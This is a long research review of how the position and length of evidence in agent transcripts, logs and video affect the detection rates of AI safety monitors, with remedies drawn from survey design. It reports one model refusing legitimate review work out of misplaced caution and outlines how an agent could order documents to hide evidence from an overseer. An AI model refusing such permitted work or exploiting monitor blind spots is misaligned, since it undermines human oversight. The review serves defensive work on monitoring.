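The three padded logs are equally long, so any difference in detection between them comes from position. Comparing the short log with the padded log that also has the event in the middle tests the effect of length. Comparing the short log with the one padded at the start mixes the effects of length and position.

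Comparing naturally short and long logs is even less reliable, because long sessions often involve harder tasks. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly notes that task difficulty and input length can both distort measurements of position bias. But Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

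### Lost in the middle, and then at the beginning

Nelson Liu and colleagues made position effects in long inputs widely known. They moved the relevant information around in inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens and found that models used it best when it was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. Later researchers who tested inputs of about 100,000 tokens did not find this "lost in the middle" pattern.

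Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the conflict in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They measured length as a share of each model's context window. They varied length and position together, placing a short passage with the relevant facts first, in the middle or last, and filling between 6 and 100 percent of the window with irrelevant text. The six models had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

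When the input filled up to about half the context window, accuracy was lowest for information in the middle. In longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end remained higher. With a full window, Llama 3 70B's reasoning was most accurate for facts at the end and least accurate for facts at the beginning. A monitor could therefore miss evidence in the middle of a shorter log and at the beginning of a longer one. These models are old, and nobody has shown that the pattern also changes at the halfway point in windows of a million tokens.

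The researchers also tested whether the models' errors came from failing to find the facts or failing to reason about them. Each passage came with a factual question and an inference question. For example, after reading that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, a model had to say whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states, and whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 74 percent of the inference questions correctly when it got the matching factual question right, but 35 percent when it got that question wrong. Position also mattered much less when the factual answer was right. Veseli and colleagues conclude that position bias in reasoning comes mostly from failing to find the information.

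The link may be weaker than it looks, because in all the printed examples both questions have the same correct answer, either true or false. A model that says "true" whenever it is unsure would get both right or both wrong, whether or not it had found anything. That would also help explain why the score is 35 percent when random guessing would give 50.

### Monitors reading 800,000 tokens

Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors on much longer transcripts. In one test, they inserted a single obvious harmful action into a harmless coding transcript. In the other, they took transcripts with subtler harmful behavior from an existing benchmark and added harmless coding sessions either before them or both before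 and after.

The monitors missed the subtler behavior 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they read the original transcript alone. These ratios depend heavily on how often the monitor missed the behavior to begin with. For example, a rise in the miss rate from 1 to 30 percent is a thirtyfold increase, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent is only a twofold increase, even though the monitor loses more detections.

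All the padding in this comparison came first, so the harmful behavior was still near the end of the transcript. According to the older research, that position should have been favorable, which suggests that length itself caused much of the drop in performance. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed the kinds of harm to look for before the transcript, leaving 800,000 tokens of other activity between the list and the harmful behavior. However, some guidance on how to judge the transcript came after it.

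When the researchers placed the obvious action at different points in a long transcript, the monitors detected it least often in the middle, especially without extended reasoning. With 500,000 tokens before the subtler behavior and 100,000 after it, one monitor's detection rate fell to 5 percent when the monitor didn't reason first. The rate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

Some of the extra misses on long transcripts could come from a higher threshold for flagging, rather than from the monitors being worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The monitors answered only yes or no, and Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false positives below 2 percent on harmless transcripts but did not measure the rate precisely. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores for harmless and harmful transcripts form two bell curves of equal width, and its threshold produces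 2 percent false positives and 95 percent detection. Raising the threshold until false positives fell to 0.1 percent would reduce detection to 73 percent. Misses would be about five times as frequent, although the scores would separate the two kinds of transcript as well as before. However, a higher threshold for long transcripts can't explain why detection varied with position in transcripts of the same length.

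The harmful behavior in these tests took up only a short stretch of the record. Evidence scattered across a session may be harder to assess. *Too Long, Didn't Model* tested something similar with novels, asking seven frontier models about the plot, the state of the story's world and how much time had passed. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

### Reasoning, repeated checks, reminders and training

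More reasoning usually improved detection in long transcripts, but not always. A larger reasoning budget did not help GPT-5.4 detect the subtler behavior when padding came before it, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget it was given.

Having the monitors check the record repeatedly during the session, rather than once at the end, also helped. At each check, the monitor read everything up to that point and gave a verdict. More frequent checks gave it more chances to see a harmful action while it was still recent. The monitors could recognize the obvious actions when the transcript stopped immediately afterwards, so their misses in the full record were mostly failures to notice the action rather than to understand it.

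Repeated checks require more processing and can produce more false alarms. Checking a 1,000-step log after every step, rereading it from the beginning each time, means processing about 500 times as many steps as one final review. Checking every 100 steps means processing 5.5 times as many. If ten checks each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, nearly 10 percent of harmless logs would trigger at least one. The real figure would be lower because the checks reread much of the same material and so would not be independent.

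An early check may also come before there is enough evidence for a verdict. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gave models a series of steps that stopped just before the first openly unethical one, and asked them to predict whether the whole series would be unethical. People scored 0.907 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad cases caught. Most models scored lower. Qwen3 models generally did worse with reasoning than without it, which seems to contradict the results on long transcripts.

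The contradiction is partly a result of how F1 works. Half of the cases were unethical, so a model that flagged every case would score 0.667. The smallest Qwen3 model scored exactly 0.667 in every subject when it didn't reason, and 0.585 when it did. The drop may only mean that it stopped flagging every case. But larger models' scores fell further, one of them by 0.208, so reasoning may well be less useful when the decisive act hasn't happened yet.

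Martin and Roger also inserted reminders after each of the agent's tool calls, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped it catch the obvious actions, but not the subtler behavior when that behavior had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A reminder can draw the monitor's attention to an entry without helping it judge what the entry means.

Further training gave the weakest results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older model, on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with artificial harmful actions inserted. It became much better at finding similar actions, but its improvement on the subtler behavior was not statistically significant. Training it to find spending policy breaches in invented company records helped slightly with the obvious actions but made it worse at detecting the subtler behavior. Making those records more varied did not help. A developer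 who tested the trained monitor only on the kind of example used in training would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### Why one monitor's result may not apply to another

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, kept the decisive information at the midpoint of each session and varied only the session's length, from 2 to 64 turns. Seven monitors had to judge whether a service's answer to one customer depended on another customer's private data. By design, a single session could not reveal this, so the monitors also received a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs.

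Average accuracy fell smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed the average. Five monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 percentage points, while Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points, though both had been nearly perfect on short sessions. A developer therefore can't infer a monitor's performance on long records from its performance on short ones, or from another monitor's average decline. Seven monitors are too few to show what makes one robust, and 64 turns is short compared with the transcripts that coding agents produce.

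A monitor's accuracy can depend as much on what it looks for as on how much it reads. In a separate test, Xu used leaks that were easy to spot because the answer was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type in place of an address. Telling seven monitors to check for this raised their average accuracy from 58.9 to 83.8 percent.

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors on records of an agent making bank transfers. The records fell into six length ranges, and the harmful ones had the violation at the beginning, middle or end. Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the average score for harmless records from the average for matching harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gap shrank to almost zero in records of more than 50,000 tokens. Some monitors rated harmless records as more suspicious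 than harmful ones, which a test counting only misses would not reveal.

In the proposed fix, one model extracts the relevant facts into a ledger, and another judges the ledger without seeing the full record. For most kinds of violation, this restored the gap to more than 1.5 points in the longest records. The neutral wording of the extraction stage also prevented refusals. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess any of the short records of one type, apparently mistaking the review for a request to help with the crime.

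However, the comparison was unfair to the ordinary monitor. The ledger's first stage had separate instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt, which also stated that acting without explicit authorization was not suspicious. Much of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model what to look for. A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same specific instructions.

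The effect of length is also uncertain for one of the four kinds of violation, because padding made up only about 6 percent of its longest records, compared with more than half for the other three. Its long records must have differed from its short ones in more than padding. The main results combine all three positions, so they don't show whether the monitors did worse at the beginning, middle or end.

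Monitors also do worse on longer real sessions. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. Monitors read each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should check, along with the evidence for it. On average, three current models found at least one correct piece of evidence 66.7 percent of the time in the shortest third of the sessions, compared with 42.2 percent in the longest third.

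The size of this drop is very uncertain because each third contains only about 33 sessions. The researchers also didn't pad the sessions or move the evidence, so the long ones may have been harder for other reasons. They proposed having ordinary software group the agent's messages and actions by task, with references to the original entries. This raised the figure for the longest sessions by 10.8 points. Across all the sessions, it usually helped monitors find evidence but didn't always help them understand the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol found correct evidence in 61 sessions instead of 55, while its score for identifying the right decision rose only from 0.480 to 0.493.

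### Finding the step that went wrong

A monitor that flags a long log is more useful if it can also identify the step that caused the problem. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Three experts labeled the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

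GPT-4o then looked for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or used binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the error. These are the percentages of correct answers when it did not know the right answer to the team's task:

| Method | Agent, automatically designed teams | Step, automatically designed teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
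|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, which often requires comparing what several agents did. None of the methods was good at finding the step, and on the automatically designed teams all three did worse than random guessing. On the hand-built team, the step-by-step method got 5 of 57 answers right (8.8 percent) and reading the whole log got 2, so the apparent advantage is only three answers.

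When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, its answer on the hand-built team's logs was within five steps of the expert label 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent for the step-by-step method. An answer that close may be enough if a person is going to read the surrounding steps anyway. Reading the whole log also used fewer tokens, about 17,000 per log instead of 88,000. Using the whole log to pick the agent and then checking only that agent's steps raised exact accuracy to 12.3 percent, but took about 149,000 tokens.

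Two of the methods create order effects through the way they search. A step-by-step reader that stops at the first apparent mistake will tend to flag early steps. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps, it has an 81 percent chance of reaching an error at step 5, but only an 8 percent chance of reaching one at step 50. Binary search doesn't favor early steps, but it can't correct a wrong choice. A 128-step log requires seven choices, so a model that makes each one correctly 90 percent of the time finds the error only 48 percent of the time.

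All three methods became less accurate on longer logs, with accuracy close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Part of this decline is unavoidable because longer logs have more steps to choose from. A random guess is right up to 20 percent of the time on the shortest logs (5 to 17 steps) and about 1 percent of the time on the longest.

Random guessing can still be too easy a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on its collection of failed customer-service tasks, mostly because of the labels. In 530 of the 596 failures, the agent gave up although no single step had made success impossible, so the label marked where it gave up, usually at or near the end. In the other 66, where replaying the run confirmed a decisive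 step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

A model with a strong recency bias could therefore score very well on such a test without understanding the log. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best simple position rule, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. After this correction, the methods they tested had no advantage on the cases where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

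The best position rule depends on how researchers define the error. Zhang and colleagues label the earliest decisive mistake, which favors methods that tend to pick early steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) includes such rules for comparison, including one that lowers a step's score the later it comes and another that picks the earliest of the five most suspicious steps. A method that traces how later steps depend on earlier ones should beat these rules before anyone credits it with finding causes.

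Length can mislead in the same way. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline tasks, a failed run was longer than a successful one in 74 percent of random pairs, but in their retail tasks the figure was only 46 percent. A monitor that had learned to rate longer runs as more likely to have failed would seem skilled on the airline tasks but do slightly worse than chance on the retail tasks.

A monitor can also flag a harmful record too early or too late to be useful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, counted a flag as correct only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the harm was complete. Some monitors were very good at separating harmful records from harmless ones, but every monitor was poor at timing its first flag when the harm built up over several requests. A detection rate that counts a flag anywhere in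 the record would not show this weakness.

### When the overseer reads a summary

Summaries shorten the record, but the order of the material can also affect the model that writes them. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave 40 sets of three news articles about abortion to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each set had one article in favor of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model wrote a short, balanced overview of each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles.

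By one measure of similarity in meaning, the overviews were closer to whichever article came first. This held for all three viewpoints, and the second and third positions did not differ significantly. Position explained a modest share of the variation in scores, about 4 to 7 percent. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

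These results show a slight tilt toward the first article, but not that the model left out important facts from the others. An overseer needs to know how often a summary mentions a harmful event, and whether that depends on where the event was in the log. Suppose a summarizer mentions the event 90 percent of the time when it is in the first part of the log and 70 percent when it is later, and the overseer flags 90 percent of the summaries that mention it. The overseer would catch 81 percent of early events and 63 percent of late ones, even if it had no position bias.

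The ledger that Yang and colleagues used is also a kind of summary, and it sometimes failed in a different way. It gave the second model the facts, but in wording so neutral that the model didn't classify the pattern as harmful. A developer therefore has to test the summarizer and the judge together, as well as check whether the event appears in the summary.

### Evidence from deployed monitors

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published how often its deployed monitors detect an event depending on where it occurs in the record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. The episode does not show whether the new monitoring works equally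 well throughout a session.

The closest published evidence comes from Martin and Roger, who used real coding sessions and instructions similar to those in Anthropic's offline monitoring. But they inserted the harmful behavior themselves, and their monitors were older than today's best models.

Developers can't find position effects by counting a monitor's flags alone. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 80 harmful actions in the first halves of sessions and 40 in the second halves. The agents may misbehave half as often late in a session, or the monitor may catch half as large a share of the late cases. To tell which, developers need to know what the monitor missed. If one session in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches 80 percent of those, people would have to read about 5,000 unflagged sessions to find one miss, and many more to learn where in a session the misses tend to occur.

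## Tests on image sequences and video

A monitor can receive the whole of a text log that fits in its context window, but it rarely receives a whole video because the model is given only a selection of still frames. Even a monitor with no position bias will miss an event that falls between two of these frames.

### How video reaches a model

Each sampled frame takes up many tokens. InternVL3, an open-weight model, uses 256 per frame, so an hour of footage at one frame per second takes up 921,600 tokens. Sampling less often uses fewer tokens but misses short events.

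If an event is shorter than the gap between sampled frames, the chance that a frame shows it is the event's length divided by the gap. A two-second event has a 20 percent chance of being captured when a system samples one frame every ten seconds. Some systems sample a fixed number of frames regardless of the recording's length. With 64 evenly spaced frames, the chance of capturing the same event is 43 percent in a five-minute clip and below 4 percent in an hour of footage. Longer recordings can therefore lower the detection rate even for a model that reads every frame perfectly.

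Keeping only the latest frames of a video creates an order effect, while sampling evenly spaced frames does not, because it misses early and late events equally often. In *MemInStream*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash four frames from the last four seconds before each question. It answered 90.6 percent of questions correctly when those frames covered all the relevant events and 21.8 percent when they covered none. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the questions, since they kept only those that Gemini and one other model got right from the relevant clips and wrong without them. But three models not used in the selection also did much better when the frames covered the events.

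### One clip in ten places

To measure position bias separately, a researcher must give the model the same frames of the event wherever it occurs. In *Video-LevelGauge*, Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this by inserting a short clip, the probe, at ten evenly spaced points among nine other videos of the same type. The combined videos lasted 7.2 minutes on average, and the model normally received six frames of the probe. It then answered a multiple-choice question about the probe, such as what a sign said or how many objects were visible.

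Some models understand video better than others, so the researchers divided each accuracy by the model's accuracy on the probe alone:

relative score at a position = accuracy with the probe there ÷ accuracy on the probe alone

A score of 100 percent means that the surrounding video did no harm. The range is the best of the ten scores minus the worst, and the variance measures how widely all ten are spread. Xia and colleagues also fitted lines and curves to the scores to sort models into five shapes: stable, better at the start, better at the end, U-shaped and irregular. These are some of the results for 1,177 questions:

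| Model | Accuracy on probe alone (%) | Average relative score (%) | Range (points) | Variance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVILA 7B | 59.8 | 81.6 | 11.5 | 12.7 | U-shaped |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.2 | 89.6 | 12.4 | 11.7 | U-shaped |
| Video-XL2 7B | 73.5 | 91.1 | 6.3 | 3.1 | U-shaped |
| InternVL3 78B | 74.2 | 97.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | Stable |
| GLM-4.5V, reasoning | 79.9 | 97.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | Stable |
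| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 98.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Stable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7 | 98.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | Stable |

For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a range of 12.4 corresponds to a difference of about 8.5 percentage points in accuracy between its best and worst positions. That is about a fifth of the accuracy it gains from seeing the probe, compared with the 25 percent it would get by guessing randomly among four options.

The range is above zero even for an unbiased model, because it compares the best and worst of ten imperfect measurements. If a fifth of the questions each had a 50% chance of being answered correctly, independently at each position, chance alone would produce a range of about 2.5. Gemini's 2.9 is therefore close to what an unbiased model would produce. All the models are now old, and even in 2025 the best of them showed almost no variation in accuracy by position.

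An average over tasks can hide a larger bias in one of them. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a range of 8.1 when it read text in the video but 31.0 when it answered questions about how objects were related. The ranges for individual tasks are noisier because each task has fewer questions.

Adding frames doesn't remove the bias. Increasing the number of probe frames from two to eight raised InternVL3 8B's accuracy on the probe alone from 59.2 to 74.9 percent, but its range also rose, from 7.7 to 8.7. Larger models were usually less biased, although the 9-billion-parameter InternVL3 had a smaller range than the 78-billion one. Li and colleagues also found less bias in larger models when they tested text, where the bias was pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters.

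Longer videos usually strengthened the bias and could change its direction. LongVILA, Video-XL2 and a third model did best on early probes in short videos, worst on middle probes in longer videos, and best on late probes in the longest videos. Text models changed in a similar way as their context windows filled. The bias was strongest when the researchers surrounded the probe with long passages of text or a mixture of text and video. An overseer that receives camera footage and incident reports would be handling such a mixture.

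Position can also affect how much detail a model reports. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, asked nine models to summarize two or four videos in one prompt and rotated the videos through every position. With pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4's summaries covered roughly a third more of a video's reference description when that video came first rather than second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries covered over 40 percent more when the video came second. Both effects nearly disappeared with four videos, and each setting used only 27 groups, so chance may explain part of them.

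GPT-5.4's summaries of the second video were often more generic, mentioning a pit stop, for example, but omitting the tire change. Such omissions matter for oversight because an overseer reading a similar summary could learn that workers stood near a machine but not that one of them removed its guard.

### Judging whether images are in order

In video, the order of the frames is often the only evidence of what happened first. For example, an overseer has to notice whether a worker switched off the power before or after opening the panel. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment with illustrated recipes of three to six steps. In the semantic task, they replaced an image with one from an unrelated recipe. In the temporal task, they swapped images. The model read the steps, saw the correct and altered sequences in random order, and chose the better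 one.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the position of a single odd image or of two swapped neighboring images. Random choice would score 50%. The researchers fine-tuned the first model, LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion parameters), on similar examples and tested the larger Gemma-4-31B without further training.

| Position of the (first) altered image | Odd image, LLaVA | Odd image, fine-tuned LLaVA | Odd image, Gemma | Swap, LLaVA | Swap, fine-tuned LLaVA | Swap, Gemma |
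|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 70 | 99 | 45 | 41 | 92 |
| 2 | 52 | 53 | 96 | 49 | 46 | 77 |
| 3 | 51 | 55 | 96 | 49 | 49 | 69 |
| 4 | 50 | 51 | 95 | 50 | 51 | 72 |
| 5 | 49 | 53 | 95 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| 6 | 59 | 55 | 95 | – | – | – |

These numbers give little support to the U-shaped curve that Ianaro and colleagues describe in one of their figures. The original LLaVA's higher score at position 6 comes from only 20 recipes, each judged in seven prompt layouts. The fine-tuned model and Gemma did best when the odd image came first and about equally well at the other positions. The recipes also differ in length, so the last image can be anywhere from third to sixth, which would spread any advantage for final images over several rows.

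Fine-tuning mostly improved accuracy at the position that was already easy to improve. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the odd image came first but by only 1 to 4 points at the next four positions, and fine-tuning didn't help with swaps overall. The pattern also depended on the prompt layout. With one layout, the fine-tuned model caught 82 percent of odd first images and 46 percent of odd second ones. With another, it caught 67 and 76 percent, respectively.

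The researchers say the effect of swap position is unchanged in the larger model, but the direction of the effect reversed. LLaVA did slightly better on late swaps, while Gemma fell from 92 percent on the first pair to 58 percent on the last. Recipe length could account for part of Gemma's decline, since only six-image recipes have a fifth pair. Its drop to 69 percent on the third pair is harder to explain by length, because 90 of the 100 recipes had a third pair.

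A smaller test showed a preference for positions regardless of content. Four models received ten sets of four historical images, shuffled and labeled A to D, and had to put each set in chronological order. LLaVA-Critic, a version of LLaVA trained to evaluate other models, answered D-C-B-A for eight sets, although that was never the right answer. Gemma got seven sets right.

### Guessing from where events usually happen

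A video model can also learn from its training data at what point in a video events tend to occur. Researchers first studied this in systems that search a video for the moment described by a sentence. Otani and colleagues' *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020) compared such systems with "blind" baselines that never see the video. In *TIME* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues cite Otani's finding that in many data sets most events come near the beginning, and warn that models may learn to guess early moments.

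Suppose 60 percent of the events in a data set fall in the first third of the video. A model that always answers "the first third" is right 60 percent of the time if the test has the same bias, but only 33 percent of the time on footage where events are evenly spread. This error differs from missing a late event, because the model may process every frame equally well and still give an early time.

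*Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding* (2022) exposed a related shortcut by masking every word of the description. Existing systems could still locate some of the right moments, using typical times and the kinds of scene that annotators often picked. *Deconfounded Video Moment Retrieval with Causal Intervention* (2021) proposed a direct test that adds a short video at the beginning or end, which shifts the event without changing it. The paper notes that timing is sometimes useful, as when the description refers to time.

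Training data can be balanced, much like counterbalancing in surveys. For questions about when an activity happens, Wang and colleagues divided each video into a start, middle and end, and used roughly equal numbers of each answer. Developers testing the trained model also have to vary the answer letters, since video models too tend to choose some letters more than others. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), the small model InternVL2 chose option E for 42 percent of questions, though E was correct for 24 percent.

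### Video that arrives as a stream

A streaming model processes frames as they arrive and must answer later questions from what it has kept, so its typical risk is losing old events. Many tests barely measure this loss because the latest frames often contain the answer. For *TwinPast* (2026), reviewers looked at questions from two popular benchmarks with only three or four recent frames. Those frames were enough to answer 54.75 percent of the sampled questions from one benchmark and 61 percent from the other. They were also enough for 32 percent of further questions from categories meant to test the past.

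*MemInStream* removed most such questions and grouped the rest by how long ago the latest relevant event had ended. AURA, a model that can access only about the last 30 seconds, scored 36.6 percent when the event had ended 10 to 30 seconds earlier and 18.0 percent when it had ended 30 to 60 seconds earlier. StreamForest, which stores compressed memories of earlier events, still scored 44.1 percent after at least five minutes. The questions differ between time ranges, so the researchers caution against reading the figures as measuring forgetting alone.

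Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoProbe*, tested much longer intervals with recordings from wearable cameras. Nine streaming models answered four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. Their average accuracy was 48 percent for events less than 3 minutes old, 51 percent at 3 to 30 minutes, 44 percent at 30 minutes to 12 hours, and 35 percent for older events. All nine did worst on the oldest events, but that group appears to contain only about 100 questions. Those questions probably all come from the week-long recordings, so the videos may also have been harder.

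Similar events also caused errors. StreamForest was right 43 percent of the time when the recording contained one other event that suggested a different answer, and 31 percent of the time when it contained three or more. With three or more, 62 percent of its answers described one of the other events. An overseer reviewing a shift in which a guard opened the same door many times could likewise attach the wrong details to the one time that mattered.

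Pang and colleagues also report that a model called VST confirmed that a kind of event had happened in 95 percent of cases, but both confirmed it and recalled the right detail in only 34 percent. The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of memory because the correct answer was always yes. Telling recognition from a habit of agreeing would require recordings in which the event never happened.

### From video questions to safety verdicts

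None of these studies measured how the timing of an event affects a safety verdict. *Video-LevelGauge* includes 49 surveillance videos from a collection of crime footage, but its questions are about what is visible, not whether anyone did something wrong.

The questions also help the model find the relevant scene. A typical one describes the scene and then asks about an object in it, much like asking a monitor directly whether the agent copied a password file. An overseer watching for violations has to notice the scene without that help, as the monitors in the long-transcript tests did. Those monitors also read far more material, in transcripts of 800,000 tokens. The ten clips in *Video-LevelGauge* amount to about 15,000 tokens for InternVL3 at six frames per clip.

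A test of a video overseer would also have to separate the model's errors from violations lost in frame sampling. It would place the same violation at several points in continuous footage, save the frames the model received, and ask only for a verdict. A miss would be the model's error if the saved frames showed the violation, and a sampling failure if they didn't. Running the same footage without the violation would show whether false alarms also depend on timing.

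## Survey remedies applied to AI overseers

Survey researchers usually accept that order will affect some answers, so they design surveys to cancel out the effects or make them measurable. This works because a pollster wants an average, such as the share of adults who support a law, and can tolerate bias in any one person's answer. An AI overseer, however, has to get individual verdicts right. A design that corrects a company's overall misconduct figures may still leave the overseer misjudging individual agents or employees.

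Developers have one advantage over pollsters, since they can have the same model judge a case afresh in several orders.

### What a developer can rearrange

Most survey designs change the order of the material, which is safe only if the order carries no information. With a log or a video, a developer can instead keep the order and change where the model starts reading.

| Material | Can a developer shuffle it? | What to vary | Has anyone tested this as a remedy? |
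|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Yes | Which answer comes first | Yes, on judge models |
| Rubric options | Yes | The order of the score descriptions | Yes, on six open-weight models |
| Independent documents | Yes, if each keeps its timestamp | The reading order | Apparently not for misconduct verdicts |
| Log entries | No | Where each excerpt starts | Apparently not |
| Video frames | No | Where each clip starts and which frames the software samples | Apparently not |

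### Random order

The simplest survey design shuffles the list separately for each respondent. No item gets the best position every time, so the average no longer favors an item because of where the researcher placed it. For an AI overseer, software would shuffle the documents in each case file before the model reads them.

The monitor described earlier gives the second of two documents half its proper weight. Its estimate was 74 percent with the customer's complaint first and 50 percent with the colleague's statement first. Randomizing the order would spread this bias evenly across cases, but each verdict would still depend on the order that case got. If the monitor flagged anything above 70 percent, it would flag about half of a batch of identical cases and pass the rest. Its average estimate would be 62 percent, still short of the correct 67, because it would discount one document in every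 case.

Random order might also make an overseer harder to manipulate. An agent that can influence the order of documents in a case file, for example by choosing their file names, could put a document that counts against it where the overseer would give it the least weight. If software shuffled the documents afterwards, the agent couldn't choose its position. This benefit is an inference from the design, not a test result.

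### Counterbalancing with a Latin square

With only a few random orders, one item may still come first too often by chance. Counterbalancing avoids this with a planned set of orders, often a Latin square, a grid where each item appears once in every row and column.

Suppose a monitor starts at even odds and reads four independent documents about one incident. A customer's complaint (A) is worth +10 decibans, a colleague's defense of the agent (B) −4, a scanner alert (C) +3 and an access record (D) −6. The correct total is +3, or a probability of 67 percent. But the monitor has a primacy effect and gives the first, second, third and fourth documents it reads 100, 80, 60 and 40 percent of their proper weight.

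| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total (decibans) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | +4.4 | 73% |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | +2.0 | 61% |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | −0.2 | 49% |
| 4 | D | A | C | B | +2.2 | 62% |

The four totals average 2.1 decibans, or 62 percent. Averaging over all 24 possible orders would give the same result, because each document gets an average weight of 70 percent in both cases. A developer can therefore cancel a pure position effect with as many orders as there are documents. The average is still below the correct 67 percent because the monitor underweights the evidence as a whole, which counterbalancing doesn't correct.

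In this square, each document also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which helps balance contrast and assimilation between neighbors. A simpler square moves the first document to the end each time (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC). Each document still appears once in every position, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders.

A pollster would give each row to a quarter of the respondents, but this corrects only the average. To correct a single verdict, the developer has to run all four rows on the same file and combine the results. Averaging the probabilities keeps more information than counting votes, which here would give only three passes and one flag. The developer could also send files to a person when the rows disagree, but nobody appears to have tested this on misconduct cases.

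Rotating the answer options works on multiple-choice questions. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), models that answer questions about audio did better when their answers were combined by majority vote across rotated lists of options than when they saw only the original order. Voting across every possible order helped further, though part of that gain may come from having more votes. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Hanna and Feng in which rotating the options often improved accuracy, while two methods that avoid option labels did not reliably improve it.

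### Split ballots

A split ballot measures an order effect without reducing it. A developer could randomly give half of all incoming records a prompt that lists the verdicts as "acceptable, unacceptable, unclear" and give the other half a prompt that lists them in reverse. Each record would get only one version, so its verdict would still be just as exposed to the bias. A gap between the two flag rates would show that the order matters, but not which version is more accurate.

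A split-ballot test needs many records because flags are rare. A developer would need about 43,000 records in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 1.0 and 1.2 percent. A swap test would usually need fewer, since it compares each record with itself in both orders, but it doubles the number of model runs. A split ballot adds no runs, so a company could run one permanently on live records.

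### Short blocks and overlapping windows

Survey designers keep interviews short, or divide them into blocks, partly because tired respondents settle for easier answers. Models don't tire, but they miss more in long records, so giving them shorter excerpts may still help. But splitting a record could separate an action from the permission that justified it.

Overlapping windows reduce that risk and also vary each event's position without reordering anything. Suppose a monitor reads a 5,000-step log in 19 windows of 500 steps, with a new window starting every 250 steps. Except for the first and last 250 steps of the log, it sees every step twice, once in the first half of a window and once in the second half. Any two steps up to 250 apart share at least one window. It processes 9,500 steps in total, 1.9 times the length of the log.

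In reaching a single verdict, the monitor can catch an event early in one window that it missed late in the previous one. Across many records, detection should depend less on where in a session an event occurs. But 19 windows also give the monitor 19 chances to raise a false alarm, and it still needs a running list of permissions and revocations to connect events that are far apart. The whole scheme is inferred from results on shorter records and repeated checks.

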